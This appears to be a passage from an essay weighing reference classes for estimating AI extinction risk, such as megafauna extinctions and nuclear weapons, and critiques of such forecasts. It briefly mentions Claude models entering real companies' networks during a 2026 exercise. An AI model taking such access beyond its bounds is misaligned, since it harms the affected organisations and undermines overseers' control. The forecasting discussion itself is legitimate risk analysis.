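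One objection is that disease and hunting drove many of these extinctions and would be irrelevant to AI. Freitas-Groff replies that the extinctions are all examples of a species expanding into an ecosystem without regard for its neighbours. This defends the mechanism well, but it doesn't justify using the frequency of extinction among these species to estimate the risk from AI. The same description covers both mammoths and rats, which thrive around people, and how often expansion leads to extinction depends on details it leaves out.

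A comparison between continents is more useful to forecasters than the overall rate. In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, 62% to 80% of megafauna died out, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where large animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for much longer. Freitas-Groff sees a parallel with a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The continents also differed in climate and wildlife, which could explain some of the contrast. If the contrast does reflect the speed of arrival, it suggests that a sudden change is several times more dangerous than a gradual one, but not how dangerous either would be for people.

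The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparison. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they criticise both utopian and dystopian accounts for treating AI as something like a separate species, and compare it instead with electricity and the internet. Some AI systems have since acted with considerable independence, although people design them, whereas mammoths had no influence on human evolution. The Claude models that entered real companies' networks during an exercise in 2026 are a closer example of harm without malice than mammoth hunting is, but they give no rate of extinction either.

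### One history of nuclear weapons

Writers on AI often compare it with nuclear technology, which also came from a scientific breakthrough, has both peaceful and military uses, and can cause harm on a global scale. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from this comparison. These writers also recognise large differences. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has created a consensus about its dangers.

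Nuclear weapons provide one case for estimating extinction risk, so *n* = 1 in Freitas-Groff's formula. This gives a 25% risk, which is the prior's 50% reduced by one observation without extinction. The United States used the bomb in war three weeks after first testing one. If the outcome is instead a new technology soon killing tens of thousands of people, it occurred in the only case, and the same prior gives 75%. Applying that prior to the 81 years since then without a nuclear war gives 0.61% a year. Saying that AI is "like nuclear weapons" therefore doesn't determine which of these estimates a forecaster should use.

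Hatz finds that researchers mostly use the nuclear weapons analogy for purposes that don't require close similarity. Some borrow concepts, such as mutual assured destruction, which one proposal adapts into "mutual assured AI malfunction". In this version, rival states threaten to attack the infrastructure that superintelligent AI needs, to deter one another from seeking dominance through it.

Others look to the history of nuclear weapons for warnings about AI. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, which suggests that rivals will also reject an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Soviet spies penetrated the secret American bomb project, and Ord concluded that a leading AI developer could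 not count on secrecy to keep rivals far behind, and so should not leave safety work until the last moment. Such evidence could inform one step of a scenario, such as how long a leading developer's head start would last, but it doesn't give a probability of catastrophe.

The analogy can also be informative where it fails. Governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly by controlling uranium and plutonium, and some researchers propose controlling advanced computer chips in the same way. The comparison partly holds because chips are also scarce physical goods, but they are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. And unlike a nuclear weapon, a trained model can be copied without repeating the training once someone releases its files.

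Hatz excluded works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, so most of her sample comes from people who thought the comparison worth studying. Her review is good evidence of how researchers use the analogy, but weaker evidence that it leads them to correct conclusions. She also reports warnings that we can observe only one course of history. Nobody can observe, for example, what would have happened if the Soviet Union had accepted the plan. She suggests that AI could also develop so fast that a different part of nuclear history becomes the best analogy before researchers finish studying the last one.

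### The argument that AI has no usable class

Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that extinction from AI has no usable reference class and that governments should not base policy on estimates of its probability. They accept that no event has a single correct reference class and treat the problem as a matter of degree. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past data an insurer uses, which is close enough to price insurance. By comparison, the top of Freitas-Groff's range is about 1,700 times the bottom.

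In their view, animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about the two main uncertainties: whether people will develop superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it. The species record does at least illustrate one way that control could matter, so this claim is too strong if it is about mechanisms, but it is much harder to rebut if it is about frequencies.

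Asteroids, like AI, pose an unprecedented risk to civilisation. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones because the process is physical and well understood. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture. Forecasters have no comparable theory linking the size of an AI system to the chance that people lose control of it.

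A forecaster with neither a reference class nor a theory could still appeal to a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply with a thought experiment in which one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another is identical except that it never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that, if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, telling the two apart would take about 100 million forecasts with a logarithmic scoring rule and about a trillion with the Brier score.

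Those enormous numbers apply when the two forecasters answer different questions, so that luck affects each score separately. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of these would concern events with a true probability below 1%. The practical conclusion still holds, because nobody has a record of 1,000 resolved forecasts about rare catastrophes.

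They object to using the estimates in policy partly because they think a state acts illegitimately when it restricts people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that limits the open release of AI models should therefore be able to explain to those disadvantaged by the limits why the danger is large enough, and it cannot do so by saying "forecasters said 10%". They also suspect that published estimates are too high, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to study or forecast its risks. They leave aside possible reasons for underestimation because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions.

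They still support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, and they favour policies that would be useful whether the risk of extinction is high or negligible.

Their argument also does not assume that AI is unimportant. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan regular tests of how close it is to doing so. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. They expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

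### Whether declining to estimate is neutral

Several replies start from the fact that governments must decide whether to act, whatever they think of the estimates. Suppose a rule would cost $100 billion and cut the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. On expected cost alone, the rule is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, even if it never states a number.

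The calculation only requires judging whether the risk is above or below 1%. Freitas-Groff's range includes values on both sides, so it would not settle this case. It could settle cases where the break-even risk falls outside the range. Anyone who accepted the range would approve a rule that broke even at one in a million and reject one that broke even at 50%.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that their principle concerns what a state may justifiably impose on people, so a government can refuse the rule without taking a view on the 1%. That is a coherent political position, but it does not show that the risk is low. They also go further, writing that restrictions on AI development are likely to *increase* existential risk. A reader of the essay points out in a comment that uncertainty should count against this prediction too. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to know which policies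 would raise it. The reader adds that policies should be helpful on balance whether the risk is high or negligible.

Another comment on the essay raises the problem, for both sides, that AI risk depends on what people do. An estimate of asteroid risk can leave out human action, because asteroids approach whether or not anyone responds. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies already try to make it controllable because customers want products that do what they ask. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe may be assuming strong safety rules or none. If the 5% already includes the effect of a rule that hasn't been passed, lawmakers can't use it as the risk of doing nothing. Forecasters could avoid this by giving separate estimates for specific policies, though each estimate would still need a basis.

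### Rival classes and the end of the argument

When two sides disagree about AI, each can pick the historical comparison that supports it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) shows how much the conclusions depend on the comparison. Makrehchi recommends independent audits and export controls when he compares AI with nuclear technology, and retraining and wage insurance when he compares it with the Industrial Revolution. Comparing it with personal computers and the internet leads him to expect a few dominant producers and widespread use. He argues that all three comparisons are partly right.

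Makrehchi also lists seven upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and infers that societies eventually absorb such shocks. One is the Columbian Exchange, the transfer of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492. European states absorbed it, but most of the indigenous population of the Americas died. So people can agree on a list of cases and still disagree about which ones ended in catastrophe.

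Critics call this exchange of favourite comparisons "reference-class tennis". Freitas-Groff accepts that there are many possible classes, but he thinks comparing several still shows what someone must believe to reach a given number. In his survey, only the record of megafauna supports an extinction risk well above 50%, so a forecaster who gives 80% has to rely on that case or on arguments that don't use these classes. The table shows how much some of the choices in his survey matter.

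| Choice | Lowest result | Highest result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which past inventions to count | 0.61% | 6.3% | 10 |
| Geometric mean or ordinary average of all classes | 0.03% | 3.8% | About 120 |
| Effect of humans on megafauna, or the average over all primates | 0.11% | 50% | 450 |
| What counts as a serious product defect | One in five billion | 58.5% | About 3 billion |

Agreeing on whether to count inventions singly or by category could narrow the estimate tenfold at most. Agreeing on whether the right comparison is humans alone or all of the hundreds of primate species would narrow it far more. However, one person chose the list of classes, so the range of estimates doesn't set limits on the true risk.

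In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, complains that people also misuse reference classes by invoking the outside view to end a discussion. He would accept this if repeated experiments had settled the exact question. The experiments on structured analogies don't meet that standard for AI, since they tested forecasts of ordinary human conflicts.

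Freitas-Groff agrees that a reference class should be the starting point. He suggests adjusting its estimate by asking how much more likely a piece of evidence would be if catastrophe were coming than if it were not. Suppose the evidence would be five times as likely. A forecaster who started at 4% has odds of 1 to 24, which become 5 to 24, or about 17%. One who started at 0.03% would reach 0.15%. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, but their estimates still differ by more than a factor of 100.
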